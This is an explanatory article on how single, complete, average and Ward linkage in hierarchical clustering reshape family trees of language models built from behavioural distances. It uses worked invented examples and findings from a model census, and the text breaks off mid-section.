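# How the choice of linkage changes family trees of language models

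## From a table of similarities to a family tree

A family tree of language models is a diagram that puts models that give similar answers on the same branch. Many models descend from others, because a developer can take a published model, train it further and release the result under a new name. Researchers draw family trees to work out this ancestry, or to find out which models tend to make the same mistakes and are therefore poor at catching each other's errors.

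Hierarchical clustering, the standard way to draw such a tree, starts from a table with one number for each pair of models and produces a dendrogram, a rooted tree with the models at its tips. The researcher has to choose a linkage, the rule that turns distances between models into a distance between groups of models. Several linkages are in common use, and they can sort the same models into different families.

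### From answers to distances

The starting table is a dissimilarity matrix, which gives a distance for each pair of models. The more differently two models behave, the larger the distance. The order of the pair doesn't matter, and a model's distance to itself is zero, so n models need n(n − 1)/2 numbers, which is 105 for 15 models and 13,530 for 165.

The simplest way to calculate the distance between two models is to subtract their agreement from one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and calculated the share on which each pair picked the same option, right or wrong. Two models that give the same answer to 244 of the 305 questions have an agreement of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2.

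When models produce scores instead of choices, one minus the correlation between their scores can serve as the distance. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) compares models as graders of students' programming work and uses the distance 1 − ρ, where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation between two models' marks. A harsh model and a lenient one that rank the students identically are at distance 0, while two models with exactly opposite rankings are at distance 2.

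A third recipe suits models that answer the same question differently each time. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, up to 30 times per prompt, and compared the resulting distributions by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ · Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ · Σ q log₂(q/m),

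with each sum running over the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If one model always answers "heads" to a coin flip and another answers "heads" half the time, the divergence is about 0.31. Bruckner averaged it over ten tasks in four languages.

Some researchers take the square root of each divergence before building the tree. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does so because the root, unlike the divergence, satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two models never exceeds the distance by way of a third. Taking the root keeps the divergences in the same order but changes their relative sizes, which can change the tree that some linkages produce.

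### The merging procedure

Suppose that one of these recipes has produced the following distances between four invented models.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **X** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Y** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Z** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

The usual algorithm is agglomerative, which means that it builds the tree from the tips towards the root. Fernández and Gómez (2025), in *mdendro*, a paper on clustering software, set it out in steps that amount to these:

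1. Put each model in a group of its own. The distance between two groups is, for now, the entry in the matrix.
2. Find the two groups with the smallest distance between them and merge them. Record that distance as the height of the join.
3. Compute the distance from the new group to every group that remains.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when all the models are in one group.

With n models, this takes n − 1 merges. The procedure is greedy, meaning it makes the best available merge at each step and never undoes one.

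In the example, W and X merge first, at height 0.2, whatever the linkage. Step 3 then requires a distance between the group {W, X} and the single model Y. The matrix gives two distances, 0.4 from W to Y and 0.5 from X to Y, and the linkage is the rule for getting a single distance from them. Fernández and Gómez note that the common methods differ only in this rule.

Tied distances can also change the tree. When two pairs of groups share the smallest distance, most software merges one pair and continues, and the choice can depend on the order of the rows in the matrix. Ties don't affect the tree under single linkage, but they can under the other common linkages. Fernández and Gómez describe 51 grapevine varieties whose 1,275 genetic distances took only 11 different values. Average linkage could produce 11,160 structurally different trees from that one matrix. Behavioural distances between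 models can take more values, but agreement over 305 questions still has only 306 possible values, so ties can occur there too.

### Four ways to measure the distance between groups

Single linkage defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their closest pair of members, one from each group. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair. Average linkage, also called UPGMA, uses the mean distance over all such pairs.

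Ward linkage instead treats each model as a point in space. It measures the spread of a group as the sum of squared distances from its members to the group's centre, which is their mean position, and merges the two groups whose union increases the total spread least. This assumes that the distances are Euclidean, meaning straight-line distances between points. The four invented models can be placed in three-dimensional space at exactly the distances in the matrix, so Ward linkage is valid for them.

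The four definitions look as if they call for four different programs. In 1967 Lance and Williams published a single formula that covers many linkages at once. If groups I and J have just merged and K is any other group, the new distance is

D(I∪J, K) = α₁·D(I, K) + α₂·D(J, K) + β·D(I, J) + γ·|D(I, K) − D(J, K)|.

Only the four coefficients change from one linkage to the next. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) lists them next to the direct definitions. In the table below, i, j and k are the numbers of models in I, J and K.

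| Linkage | Distance between groups I and J | α₁ | α₂ | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | smallest d(x, y), x in I and y in J | ½ | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| Complete | largest d(x, y), x in I and y in J | ½ | ½ | 0 | +½ |
| Average | sum of all d(x, y), divided by i·j | i/(i+j) | j/(i+j) | 0 | 0 |
| Ward | i·j/(i+j) × squared distance between the two centres | (i+k)/(i+j+k) | (j+k)/(i+j+k) | −k/(i+j+k) | 0 |

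The coefficients for single linkage make the formula return the smaller of two distances, because half the sum of two numbers minus half their difference equals the smaller number. Complete linkage adds half the difference instead, which gives the larger number. For {W, X} and Y, single linkage gives ½(0.4 + 0.5) − ½(0.1) = 0.4, complete linkage gives 0.5, and average linkage gives 0.45.

For Ward linkage, the formula has to start from squared distances: ⅔ × 0.16 + ⅔ × 0.25 − ⅓ × 0.04 = 0.26, whose square root is about 0.51. This update gives twice the value of the direct definition in the table, but the factor is the same for every pair of groups, so it doesn't affect which groups merge. According to *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011), Lance and Williams did not consider Ward linkage in their 1967 paper, and Wishart worked out its coefficients in 1969.

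The update uses three distances and the sizes of the groups, without returning to the original matrix. After a few merges, the algorithm is working with distances that the linkage has produced, and a difference in one update can change which groups are closest at the next step.

In the example, Y joins {W, X} next and Z joins last under all four linkages, but the merge heights differ. For Ward linkage, the next table gives the square roots of the heights to keep them on the scale of the original distances.

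| Linkage | W and X join | Y joins them | Z joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Complete | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Ward | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

### How to read a dendrogram

A dendrogram usually has the models along the bottom and an axis of heights up the side. Each horizontal bar shows two groups merging, and its height is the distance between them. The distance between two models according to the tree is the height at which their lines first meet.

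A cut is a horizontal slice through the tree at one height, and each branch it crosses becomes a separate group. Cutting just below the top join gives two families, and cutting just below the next join down gives three. In the example, cutting into two families gives {W, X, Y} and {Z} under all four linkages. Cutting at a fixed height is riskier because the four trees have the same shape but not all the same join heights. At 0.48, single and average linkage still give those two families, but complete and Ward linkage give {W, X}, {Y} and {Z} because they join Y to {W, X} above that height.

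Vertical lines also need careful reading, because their length depends partly on the linkage. EPFL's *Hierarchical clustering*, a university course page, teaches students to treat a long vertical line as a sign of real structure, since it means that a group stayed apart from everything else over a wide range of heights. That is reasonable, within limits, but the line above {W, X, Y} is 0.30 long under single linkage and 0.44 under Ward linkage, for the same three models and matrix.

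The order of the models from left to right has no meaning. A dendrogram consists of nested groups and their heights, and swapping the two branches below a join changes neither. A tree of four models can be drawn in 8 ways, and a tree of 15 models in 16,384. When the example is drawn in the order W, X, Y, Z, the models Y and Z are next to each other, even though their distance of 0.9 is the largest in the matrix.

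### What happens to the original distances

The cophenetic distance between two models is the height at which they first join the same group. These distances for every pair form a second matrix, which is the same size as the first but contains much less information. A tree of 15 models has 14 joins, so at most 14 different heights replace the 105 original distances.

The second matrix also has a special form. A dissimilarity d is ultrametric if, for any three models x, y and z,

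d(x, z) ≤ max{d(x, y), d(y, z)}.

Equivalently, the two largest of the three distances are equal. W, X and Y fail this test in the original matrix, where their distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. They pass in the average-linkage tree, where their distances are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.45. Every dendrogram has this property if each join is at least as high as the joins beneath it, which is always true for the four linkages here. Conversely, each ultrametric corresponds to exactly one dendrogram.

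Drawing a dendrogram therefore means replacing the measured distances with ultrametric ones. In the example, Z is closer to X (0.7) than to Y (0.9), but average linkage sets both distances to 0.8. A biologist might defend this replacement by arguing that if all lineages change at the same steady rate, two sister species are equally far from any third species. Whether a similar assumption holds for language models has to be tested, and measured distances are rarely ultrametric to begin with.

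If the distances are ultrametric, single, complete and average linkage all produce the same tree. Suppose P and Q are the closest two models, and R is any third model. The distance between P and Q is the smallest of the three, so the other two must be equal, and R is exactly as far from P as from Q. The minimum, maximum and mean of two equal numbers are the same, so all three linkages compute the same updated matrix. That matrix is also ultrametric, so the same argument applies to each later join until one group is left. Ties don't change this result, because tied joins end up at the same height and look like one join with several branches.

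*Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (Dreveton, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid cluster as a group in which each member is closer to every other member than to any outsider. It proves that, for ordinary matrices too, single, complete and average linkage always include every valid cluster in their trees. Both {W, X} and {W, X, Y} meet the definition, so those three linkages were bound to find them. Ward linkage also found them, but it can miss a valid cluster because its update depends on the sizes of the groups as well as the distances.

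### Two measures of agreement

The cophenetic correlation, which Sokal and Rohlf introduced in 1962, is one of two statistics often used in work on model trees. It compares a tree with the distance matrix it was built from. Fernández and Gómez define it as the Pearson correlation, over all pairs of models, between the original distances and the heights at which the pairs join. A value near 1 means that pairs far apart in the matrix also join high in the tree.

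The cophenetic correlation is 0.96 for all four linkages in the four-model example. Stretching or shifting all the join heights uniformly doesn't change a correlation, so it doesn't show the difference between Z joining at 0.70 in one tree and at 0.95 in another. Fernández and Gómez's software also reports a figure that does show this difference, the range of the join heights divided by the range of the original distances. In the example, this is 0.71 under single linkage and 1.07 under Ward linkage. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses "cophenetic correlation" differently, for a correlation between the join heights of two different trees, which measures how alike the trees are rather than how well either one fits its data.

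The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, compares two groupings of the same models: two cuts, for instance, or a cut and a list of known developers. It builds on the plain Rand index (RI), the share of pairs that both groupings treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Hubert and Arabie's correction of 1985, which *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) uses to score clusters of words, removes it:

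ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI).

The expected value is the average over random groupings with the same group sizes. An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree only as much as expected by chance.

The correction can be large. The cut at 0.48 gave {W, X, Y} and {Z} under single linkage but {W, X}, {Y} and {Z} under complete linkage. Four of the six pairs of models are either together in both groupings or apart in both, so the Rand index is 0.67. Random groupings of the same sizes would have an average Rand index of 0.5, so the ARI is (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

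Neither statistic shows whether the models form families at all. The algorithm returns a complete tree for every matrix, even one in which all the models are about equally far apart, and cutting that tree gives as many groups as the researcher asks for. The four invented models were an easy case because their tree kept the same shape under every linkage. With real models, different linkages do produce different trees. Most readers of a published tree see the result of only one linkage, so they have to ask whether each group reflects similarities between the models or the choice of linkage.

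## Seven models, one matrix, three family groupings

An invented example with seven models shows how different linkages can group the same models into different families. Each model has a score on a single behavioural scale, such as the percentage of borderline requests it refuses. Three developers, X, Y and Z, built the models.

| Model | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
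| Developer | X | X | Y | Y | Z | Z | Z |
| Score | 0 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 15.9 |

The distance between two models is the absolute difference between their scores, which gives 21 distances. The scores are points on a line, so these distances are Euclidean and Ward linkage is valid for them.

| | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2.4 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 15.9 |
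| **b** | | 3.4 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| **c** | | | 1.8 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **d** | | | | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| **e** | | | | | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| **f** | | | | | | 3.7 |

The widest gap between neighbouring models on the scale is 3.7, between f and g, which both come from developer Z. A linkage may therefore fail to group the models by developer, even though the developers don't overlap on the scale.

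### Six merges under each linkage

The next table lists the merges in order, with the height of each. For Ward linkage, it gives both the increase in the sum of squared distances to the group centres and the height that the Python library SciPy returns. That height is the square root of twice the increase, so it is in the same units as the scores.

| Merge | Single | Average | Complete | Ward: cost (height) |
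|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c + d, 1.8 | c + d, 1.8 | c + d, 1.8 | c + d, 1.62 (1.80) |
| 2 | e + f, 2.0 | e + f, 2.0 | e + f, 2.0 | e + f, 2.00 (2.00) |
| 3 | a + b, 2.4 | a + b, 2.4 | a + b, 2.4 | a + b, 2.88 (2.40) |
| 4 | cd + ef, 2.6 | cd + ef, 4.5 | ef + g, 5.7 | ef + g, 14.73 (5.43) |
| 5 | ab + cdef, 3.4 | cdef + g, 6.95 | ab + cd, 7.6 | ab + cd, 30.25 (7.78) |
| 6 | abcdef + g, 3.7 | ab + cdefg, 9.14 | abcd + efg, 15.9 | abcd + efg, 133.26 (16.33) |

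The first three merges are the same in every tree. Under single, average and complete linkage, the pairs ab, cd and ef had to appear in the tree because they are valid clusters as Dreveton and colleagues define them. No other group of two to six models in this matrix is valid, so this guarantee doesn't apply to later merges, and the trees differ from the fourth merge onwards.

The Stanford NLP textbook page *Single-link and complete-link clustering* has an example with the same pattern. Single and complete linkage group its eight documents into the same four pairs, but then join those pairs differently.

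### The fourth merge

After three merges, the groups are ab, cd, ef and the single model g. The fourth merge must join two groups that are next to each other on the scale, which leaves three candidates, because any other merge would have a greater distance under all four linkages.

| Linkage | ab + cd | cd + ef | ef + g | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single (closest pair) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.7 | cd + ef |
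| Average (mean distance) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | cd + ef |
| Complete (farthest pair) | 7.6 | 6.4 | 5.7 | ef + g |
| Ward (cost) | 30.25 | 20.25 | 14.73 | ef + g |

Single linkage compares only the gaps between neighbouring groups, and the smallest is the gap of 2.6 between d and e. When the models lie on a line, the last join is always across the widest gap. Here that is the gap of 3.7 between f and g, so g stays alone until the end, even though the other two models from developer Z are next to it.

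Average linkage also joins cd and ef, but by a small margin. The four distances between those two groups are 2.6, 4.4, 4.6 and 6.4, with a mean of 4.5. The distances from g to e and f are 5.7 and 3.7, with a mean of 4.7. The mean distance from the new group is then 6.95 for g and 7.75 for ab, so g joins next and ab joins last.

Complete linkage uses the largest distance in each set, which reverses the order. The distance is now 6.4 between cd and ef but 5.7 between ef and g, so ef merges with g, completing developer Z's family. Stanford NLP describes the rule as choosing the merge with the smallest diameter, the distance between the two most dissimilar members of the merged group. The next merge joins ab to cd at a diameter of 7.6, because joining cd to efg would give 10.1.

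Ward linkage also joins ef with g, but for a different reason. The centres of cd and ef are 4.5 apart, and the centre of ef is 4.7 from g, so on distance alone Ward linkage would join cd with ef, as average linkage does. But it multiplies the squared distance by the size factor i·j/(i+j), which is 1 for two pairs and ⅔ for a pair and a single model. The result is 20.25 for cd and ef and 14.73 for ef and g, which is lower because g is a single model.

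The average-linkage tree is odd even when judged by mean distances. Developer Y's models are a mean distance of 5.5 from developer X's two models and 6.07 from developer Z's three, so Y would join X if each developer were treated as one group. Average linkage never compares those two numbers, because it merges cd with ef while g is still separate.

### A continuous range of linkages

Fernández and Gómez (2019), in *Versatile linkage*, give a smaller example of the same split. Four people, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, stand on a line with gaps of 7, 9 and 12 between them. Alice and Bob merge first. Carol is 9 from Bob, 16 from Alice and 12 from Dave. Single linkage takes Carol's distance to the merged pair as 9, so it puts her with Alice and Bob. Average linkage takes it as 12.5 and complete linkage as 16, so both put her with Dave instead.

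The paper derives all three linkages from one formula, the generalised mean. To get the distance between two groups, the formula raises each distance between a member of one and a member of the other to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives average linkage. As p becomes very negative, the smallest distance dominates and the result approaches single linkage, and as p becomes very large, it approaches complete linkage.

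For the seven models, p = −10 already gives the same two families as single linkage. Both p = −5 and p = 3 give the average-linkage families, and p = 4 gives the complete-linkage families. Single, average and complete linkage are three settings of one adjustable rule, and the matrix can't be used to determine which setting is right for language models.

### Where developer Y ends up

Cutting each tree into two and then three groups gives the following families. The last column is the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the three-group cut and the grouping by the three developers.

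| Linkage | Two groups | Three groups | ARI with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | abcdef and g | ab, cdef and g | 0.31 |
| Average | ab and cdefg | ab, cdef and g | 0.31 |
| Complete | abcd and efg | ab, cd and efg | 1 |
| Ward | abcd and efg | ab, cd and efg | 1 |

In the two-group cut, average linkage groups developer Y's models with developer Z's, while complete and Ward linkage group them with developer X's. Single linkage groups all three developers' models together, except for g. From the same 21 numbers, a paper that published only the average-linkage tree could report that Y and Z make similar models, and one that published only the complete-linkage tree could report the same of X and Y.

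The two-group cuts agree about as well as random groupings would. The adjusted Rand index is 0.10 between single and complete linkage, 0.05 between average and complete linkage, and −0.17, below chance, between single and average linkage. Yet a cut into four groups gives ab, cd, ef and g under every linkage, so agreement at one cut is weak evidence of agreement higher in the tree.

In the three-group cut, complete and Ward linkage group the models exactly by developer. The scores are hand-picked, and a small change in one of them rearranges the families, so this result doesn't show that these linkages are better in general. In the next table, only g moves.

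| Score of g | Single | Average | Complete and Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | ab and cdefg | abcd and efg | abcd and efg |
| 15.9 | abcdef and g | ab and cdefg | abcd and efg |
| 17.0 | abcdef and g | abcdef and g | ab and cdefg |

Lowering g's score by 0.4 changes the families under single and average linkage. Raising it by 1.1 changes them under average, complete and Ward linkage, and complete and Ward are now the ones that put Y with Z. If the scores were refusal rates from a test of 1,000 independent requests, the standard error of g's score would be about 1.2 percentage points, so both changes to the score would be within ordinary sampling error. Models c and d can change families even though their scores, and their distances to a, b, e and f, stay the same.

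### The best fit splits a developer

A researcher with several trees for one matrix might keep the one that fits the distances best. Fernández and Gómez suggest choosing p this way, by computing trees for a range of values and comparing them on measures such as the cophenetic correlation. The next table gives that correlation for the seven models, along with the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between the measured distance between two models and the height at which they join.

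| Linkage | Cophenetic correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.66 | 3.7 |
| Average | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| Complete | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| Ward (SciPy heights) | 0.64 | 4.8 |

Average linkage is best on both measures, but its three-group cut splits developer Z and merges two of Z's models with Y's. The two linkages that recover the developers have the lowest correlations. The calculation doesn't use the developers' names, so a tree can fit the 21 distances slightly better while placing one model in the wrong developer's family.

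Average linkage also has a built-in advantage on this test. Fahey, Hoşten and colleagues (2008) prove in *Least Squares Methods for Equidistant Tree Reconstruction* that, for the tree shape average linkage produces, no other join heights have a smaller sum of squared differences from the measured distances. Each height is the mean of the distances it replaces. *Ultrametric Fitting by Gradient Descent* (2019) gives the same result as a reason to treat average linkage as an approximate way to find the closest ultrametric.

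*Ultrametric Component Analysis with Application to Analysis of Text and of Emotion* (2013) explains that single linkage never joins two models at a height above their measured distance, and complete linkage never joins them below it. Models a and g are 15.9 apart but join at 3.7 under single linkage. Models d and e are only 2.6 apart but join at 15.9 under complete linkage, which also joins a and g at that height.

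Keeping each tree's shape but replacing its heights with mean distances separates the effect of the shape from that of the heights. The correlation then rises to 0.67 for the single-linkage tree and 0.65 for the shape that complete and Ward linkage share. Average linkage still has the highest correlation, 0.68, so its shape fits these distances slightly better. But the square of 0.68 is 0.46, so even the best of the four trees accounts for less than half of the variation in the distances.

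Average linkage is not certain to give the best fit either. Fahey and colleagues give an example with four items and distances d(1,2) = 1, d(1,3) = 2, d(1,4) = 20, d(2,3) = 10, d(2,4) = 28 and d(3,4) = 5. Average linkage pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, which gives a squared error of 388. A tree that joins 1 and 2, then adds 3 and then 4, has a squared error of about 305. Single linkage produces this second shape, and even with the heights that single linkage assigns, the tree's cophenetic correlation is 0.69, compared with 0.58 for average linkage. The paper shows that the difference in squared error between the two shapes can grow without limit as the distance between items 2 and 4 increases.

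On real data, average linkage usually fits the distances well. Fernández and Gómez compared linkages on four standard datasets of 106 to 195 items, and the rules that use some form of averaging gave the highest correlations. PRIMER-e's *Single and complete linkage*, a software tutorial that clusters sampling sites, reports correlations of 0.797 for average linkage, 0.722 for complete and 0.633 for single. Average and complete linkage both found four groups there, but they assigned five sites differently. The correlations vary much more between linkages than in the seven-model example, but they measure only fit to the distances and don't show whether the groups are real.

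The cophenetic correlation for Ward linkage also depends on how the software reports heights. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* warns that some programs report the value of Ward's criterion at each merge and others its square root. The same groups merge either way, provided that each program gets its input in the form it requires, but using the criterion values without the square root lowers the seven-model tree's correlation from 0.64 to 0.62. *Anytime Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) avoids the mismatch in units by building the tree with Ward linkage and then using mean distances as the heights, which gives 0.65 here. These conventions change the correlation about as much as the choice of linkage does, so ranking linkages by cophenetic correlation means little here unless researchers say which heights they used.

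### An exact tree that no linkage can draw

All four trees fit poorly because the distances are far from ultrametric. Distances are ultrametric if the two largest are equal in every set of three points. For three different points on a line, the largest distance is the sum of the other two, so the two largest are never equal. The seven models form 35 sets of three, and all of them fail the test.

A tree whose branches can differ in length can still reproduce all 21 distances exactly. That tree is the line itself, a path from a to g through the other five models, and the distance between two models is the length of the path between them. If the root is halfway between a and g, at a score of 7.95, then a and g are both 7.95 from the root and d is only 0.35 away. A dendrogram has to put every model at the same distance from the root, so it cannot show this tree.

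Petrov and Salimov (2024), in *A note on generalized four-point inequality*, set out the condition for an exact fit of this kind. Any four models can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances. The two largest sums have to be equal. For a, c, e and g, the sums are:

- ac + eg = 5.8 + 5.7 = 11.5
- ae + cg = 10.2 + 10.1 = 20.3
- ag + ce = 15.9 + 4.4 = 20.3

This works for any four points on a line, because the two larger sums both count the middle stretch twice and each outer stretch once. All 35 sets of four models therefore pass. The paper cites a theorem by Buneman that a finite set of distances exactly fits some tree if and only if every set of four passes. Ultrametrics are a special case of distances that meet this condition.

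Different linkages could therefore put developer Y in different families even when a test shows that the distances between models fit a tree perfectly. The test allows unequal branches, which the linkages don't. Single, average and complete linkage are certain to agree only if the distances pass the stricter three-model test.

Passing the four-model test is also weak evidence of ancestry. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2023), a study of how people judge likeness, points out that a one-dimensional scale is a special case of a tree with unequal branches. Distances that fit a tree perfectly may therefore come from only a single scale. Seven models with no common ancestor that differ only in how often they refuse requests would pass the test just as well as seven models from one family.

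## When one pair of models decides: single and complete linkage

Single linkage measures the distance between two groups by the closest pair of models, one from each group, and complete linkage by the farthest pair. Because each distance depends on a single pair, one unusual model or one inaccurate distance can change the resulting families.

### How one model can join two families

Suppose family X has three models, with scores of 0, 1 and 2 on a behavioural scale, and family Y has three, with scores of 8, 9 and 10. A stray model from neither family scores 14. The distance between two models is again the difference between their scores. Under all four linkages, cutting the tree into two groups puts family X in one group and family Y with the stray in the other.

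If we add an eighth model, a bridge with a score of 4.9, single linkage joins it to family X at a height of 2.9, then adds family Y at 3.1 and finally the stray at 4. The two-group cut now puts both families and the bridge in one group and the stray alone in the other. This joining of distant models through a series of close intermediate ones is called chaining.

| Linkage | Height at which X and Y join, without the bridge | With the bridge | Two groups with the bridge |
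|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 6 | 3.1 | X, bridge and Y; stray |
| Average | 9.25 | 8.28 | X and bridge; Y and stray |
| Complete | 14 | 14 | X and bridge; Y and stray |
| Ward (SciPy heights) | 17.13 | 16.55 | X and bridge; Y and stray |

The other three linkages put the bridge with family X, which is slightly nearer, and keep the families apart. Under single linkage, the adjusted Rand index between the old and new groupings of the original seven models is −0.08, slightly worse than chance, even though none of the 21 distances between those models has changed.

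Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, describe single linkage in terms of paths from one point to another through any number of other points. Here the points are models. Each path has a longest hop, and two models join at the height of the smallest of these longest hops. Without the bridge, every path from X to Y includes a hop of at least 6. With it, each of the nine pairs with one model from each family has a path whose longest hop is only 3.1, so all nine join at that height.

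The two-group cut of the single-linkage tree fails partly because of the stray, which is 4 from its nearest neighbour, farther than either hop across the bridge, and so takes up one of the two groups. Any bridge with a score between 4 and 6 has this effect. Cutting the tree into three groups gives X with the bridge, Y, and the stray, just as the other linkages do. In a larger collection with many strays, a researcher might have to cut the tree into many groups before two chained families separate.

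A longer chain can remove the families from the tree. If five models with scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 fill the gap instead, all eleven models from 0 to 10 join at a height of 1. Carlsson and Mémoli point out that equally spaced points on a line give the same single-linkage tree as points that are all that same distance from one another. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the tree whether the eleven models are all 1 apart or form a chain whose ends are 10 apart.

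### Bridging models in a census of real models

Bruckner's July 2026 census of 165 served models includes some that could act as bridges. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B is a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, but it was closer to Qwen models, at a distance of 0.303, than to any Llama checkpoint. For comparison, the median distance between different models, measured on half of each model's answers, was 0.463. Bruckner's explanation is that heavy further training overwrote the habits Nemotron had inherited. That is plausible, but the census did not compare the model before and after that training.

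Models from other developers also fell within the Qwen neighbourhood, including Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 Pro and inclusionAI's Ling 2.6 1T. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from a Qwen3 model, about the same as the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers (0.140).

Not all of these cases would cause chaining. Palmyra X5 is so close to one Qwen model that it adds little to the paths that model already provides. Nemotron is more likely to cause chaining, because it could lower the height at which Qwen and Llama join under single linkage. Whether it would depends on how its distance from the nearest Llama checkpoint compares with the other routes between the two families. Bruckner's census shows that intermediate models exist, but its tree uses average linkage, so it is not an example of chaining.

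A derivative can stay close to its family. Cogito v2.1 671B, which Deep Cogito trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek checkpoints, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308.

### The case for single linkage

Single linkage has the strongest theoretical support of the common linkages. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that it is the only method that satisfies three conditions, assuming that the distances obey the triangle inequality. In plain terms, the conditions are:

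1. Two models on their own join at the distance between them.
2. Shrinking distances, even to zero, or adding models never raises the height at which two models join.
3. No two models join below the smallest distance in the matrix.

The eight-model example shows why these conditions leave only one possible height for each pair. A path with no hop longer than 3.1 connects the models that score 0 and 10. By condition 1, two models 3.1 apart would join at 3.1 if they were the only models. By condition 2, moving them closer and adding the other models can't raise that height. So every neighbouring pair on the path has joined by 3.1, and so have the two ends.

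The height can't be lower than 3.1 either. If we shrink X and the bridge to one point and Y to another, the smallest remaining distance is 3.1, so by condition 3 nothing joins below that height. By condition 2, the shrinking can't have raised the height, so the original height was at least 3.1. The models must therefore join at exactly 3.1, as they do under single linkage.

Complete and average linkage fail condition 2. In an example from the same paper, the distance from model A to C is 3, from A to B is 4, and from B to C is 5. Both linkages join A and C at height 3. If B moves to a distance of 2 from A and 4 from C, A joins B first, and C joins them at height 4 under complete linkage or 3.5 under average linkage. A and C now join at a greater height, although no distance has increased.

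The second argument for single linkage is its stability. If no distance changes by more than some amount η, no join height changes by more than η. Each hop on the path that sets the height for two models grows by at most η, so its longest hop does too, and the join height rises by at most η. The same argument in reverse shows that the height falls by at most η. The proof doesn't need the triangle inequality.

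The other linkages have no such guarantee. Suppose that three models score 0, 1 and 2.01, and the middle score then rises to 1.01. The height at which the first two models join rises from 1 to 1.01 under single linkage, but to 1.51 under average linkage and 2.01 under complete linkage. The middle model is now closer to the third model than to the first, so it joins the third before the first. Ordinary sampling error could easily change a score by 0.01.

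The guarantee covers heights, but people usually read family trees for their groups. In the seven-model example, lowering g's score by 0.4 moved no single-linkage height by more than 0.4, but it still changed the two-group cut. The guarantee also doesn't rule out large effects from adding a model. If the triangle inequality holds, a new model can lower a join height by as much as its distance from the nearest existing model. The bridge was 2.9 from family X and lowered the height at which the families join by exactly 2.9.

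The distances may also have large errors. Bruckner compared deployments of the same model by different providers and found a median distance of 0.227, not far below the 0.303 between Nemotron and Qwen.

### Stable trees with sprawling groups

Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, argues that results like Carlsson and Mémoli's should cast doubt on the axioms, not on every other linkage. Single linkage also did best in Fisher and Van Ness's 1971 comparison of standard methods, meeting eight of nine criteria. Yet it is known to chain and to group very dissimilar items together. Hennig counts conditions like the second one above among the most restrictive. It seems reasonable for A to join C later once B has become a closer partner, but condition 2 forbids it.

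The link to earlier theory is also disputed. Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no method that returns a single grouping can meet three seemingly natural requirements. Carlsson and Mémoli present their theorem as the corresponding positive result for trees, but *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) calls this connection "somewhat unclear" because the two sets of conditions don't match closely.

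A group can be stable without being meaningful. Hennig gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. K-means, which divides points around a chosen number of centres, splits them into the same two halves almost every time, although the points contain no separate groups.

How much chaining matters depends on what the tree is for. A researcher looking for models that make the same mistakes needs groups in which every pair is similar, and a chain may include pairs that aren't. The case against single linkage is weaker when the tree is meant to show ancestry. If a developer releases ten versions of a model, each trained from the one before, the first and tenth may behave very differently and still belong to one lineage. Hennig makes a similar point about biological species, whose members can vary so much that complete linkage is unsuitable for finding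 them. But a chain of similar models doesn't prove descent, as the models from other developers in the Qwen neighbourhood show.

### Attempts to prevent chaining

Martínez-Pérez (2014), in *On the Properties of α-Unchaining Single Linkage Hierarchical Clustering*, studies a modified method called SL(α), which doesn't let two large groups join through a single link. When two groups come within a distance t of each other, the method looks for the largest set of models that includes members of both groups and has every pair within t. Call its size m. It also finds the largest such set inside each group, and s is the smaller of those two sizes. The groups merge only if

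α(m − 1) ≥ s − 1.

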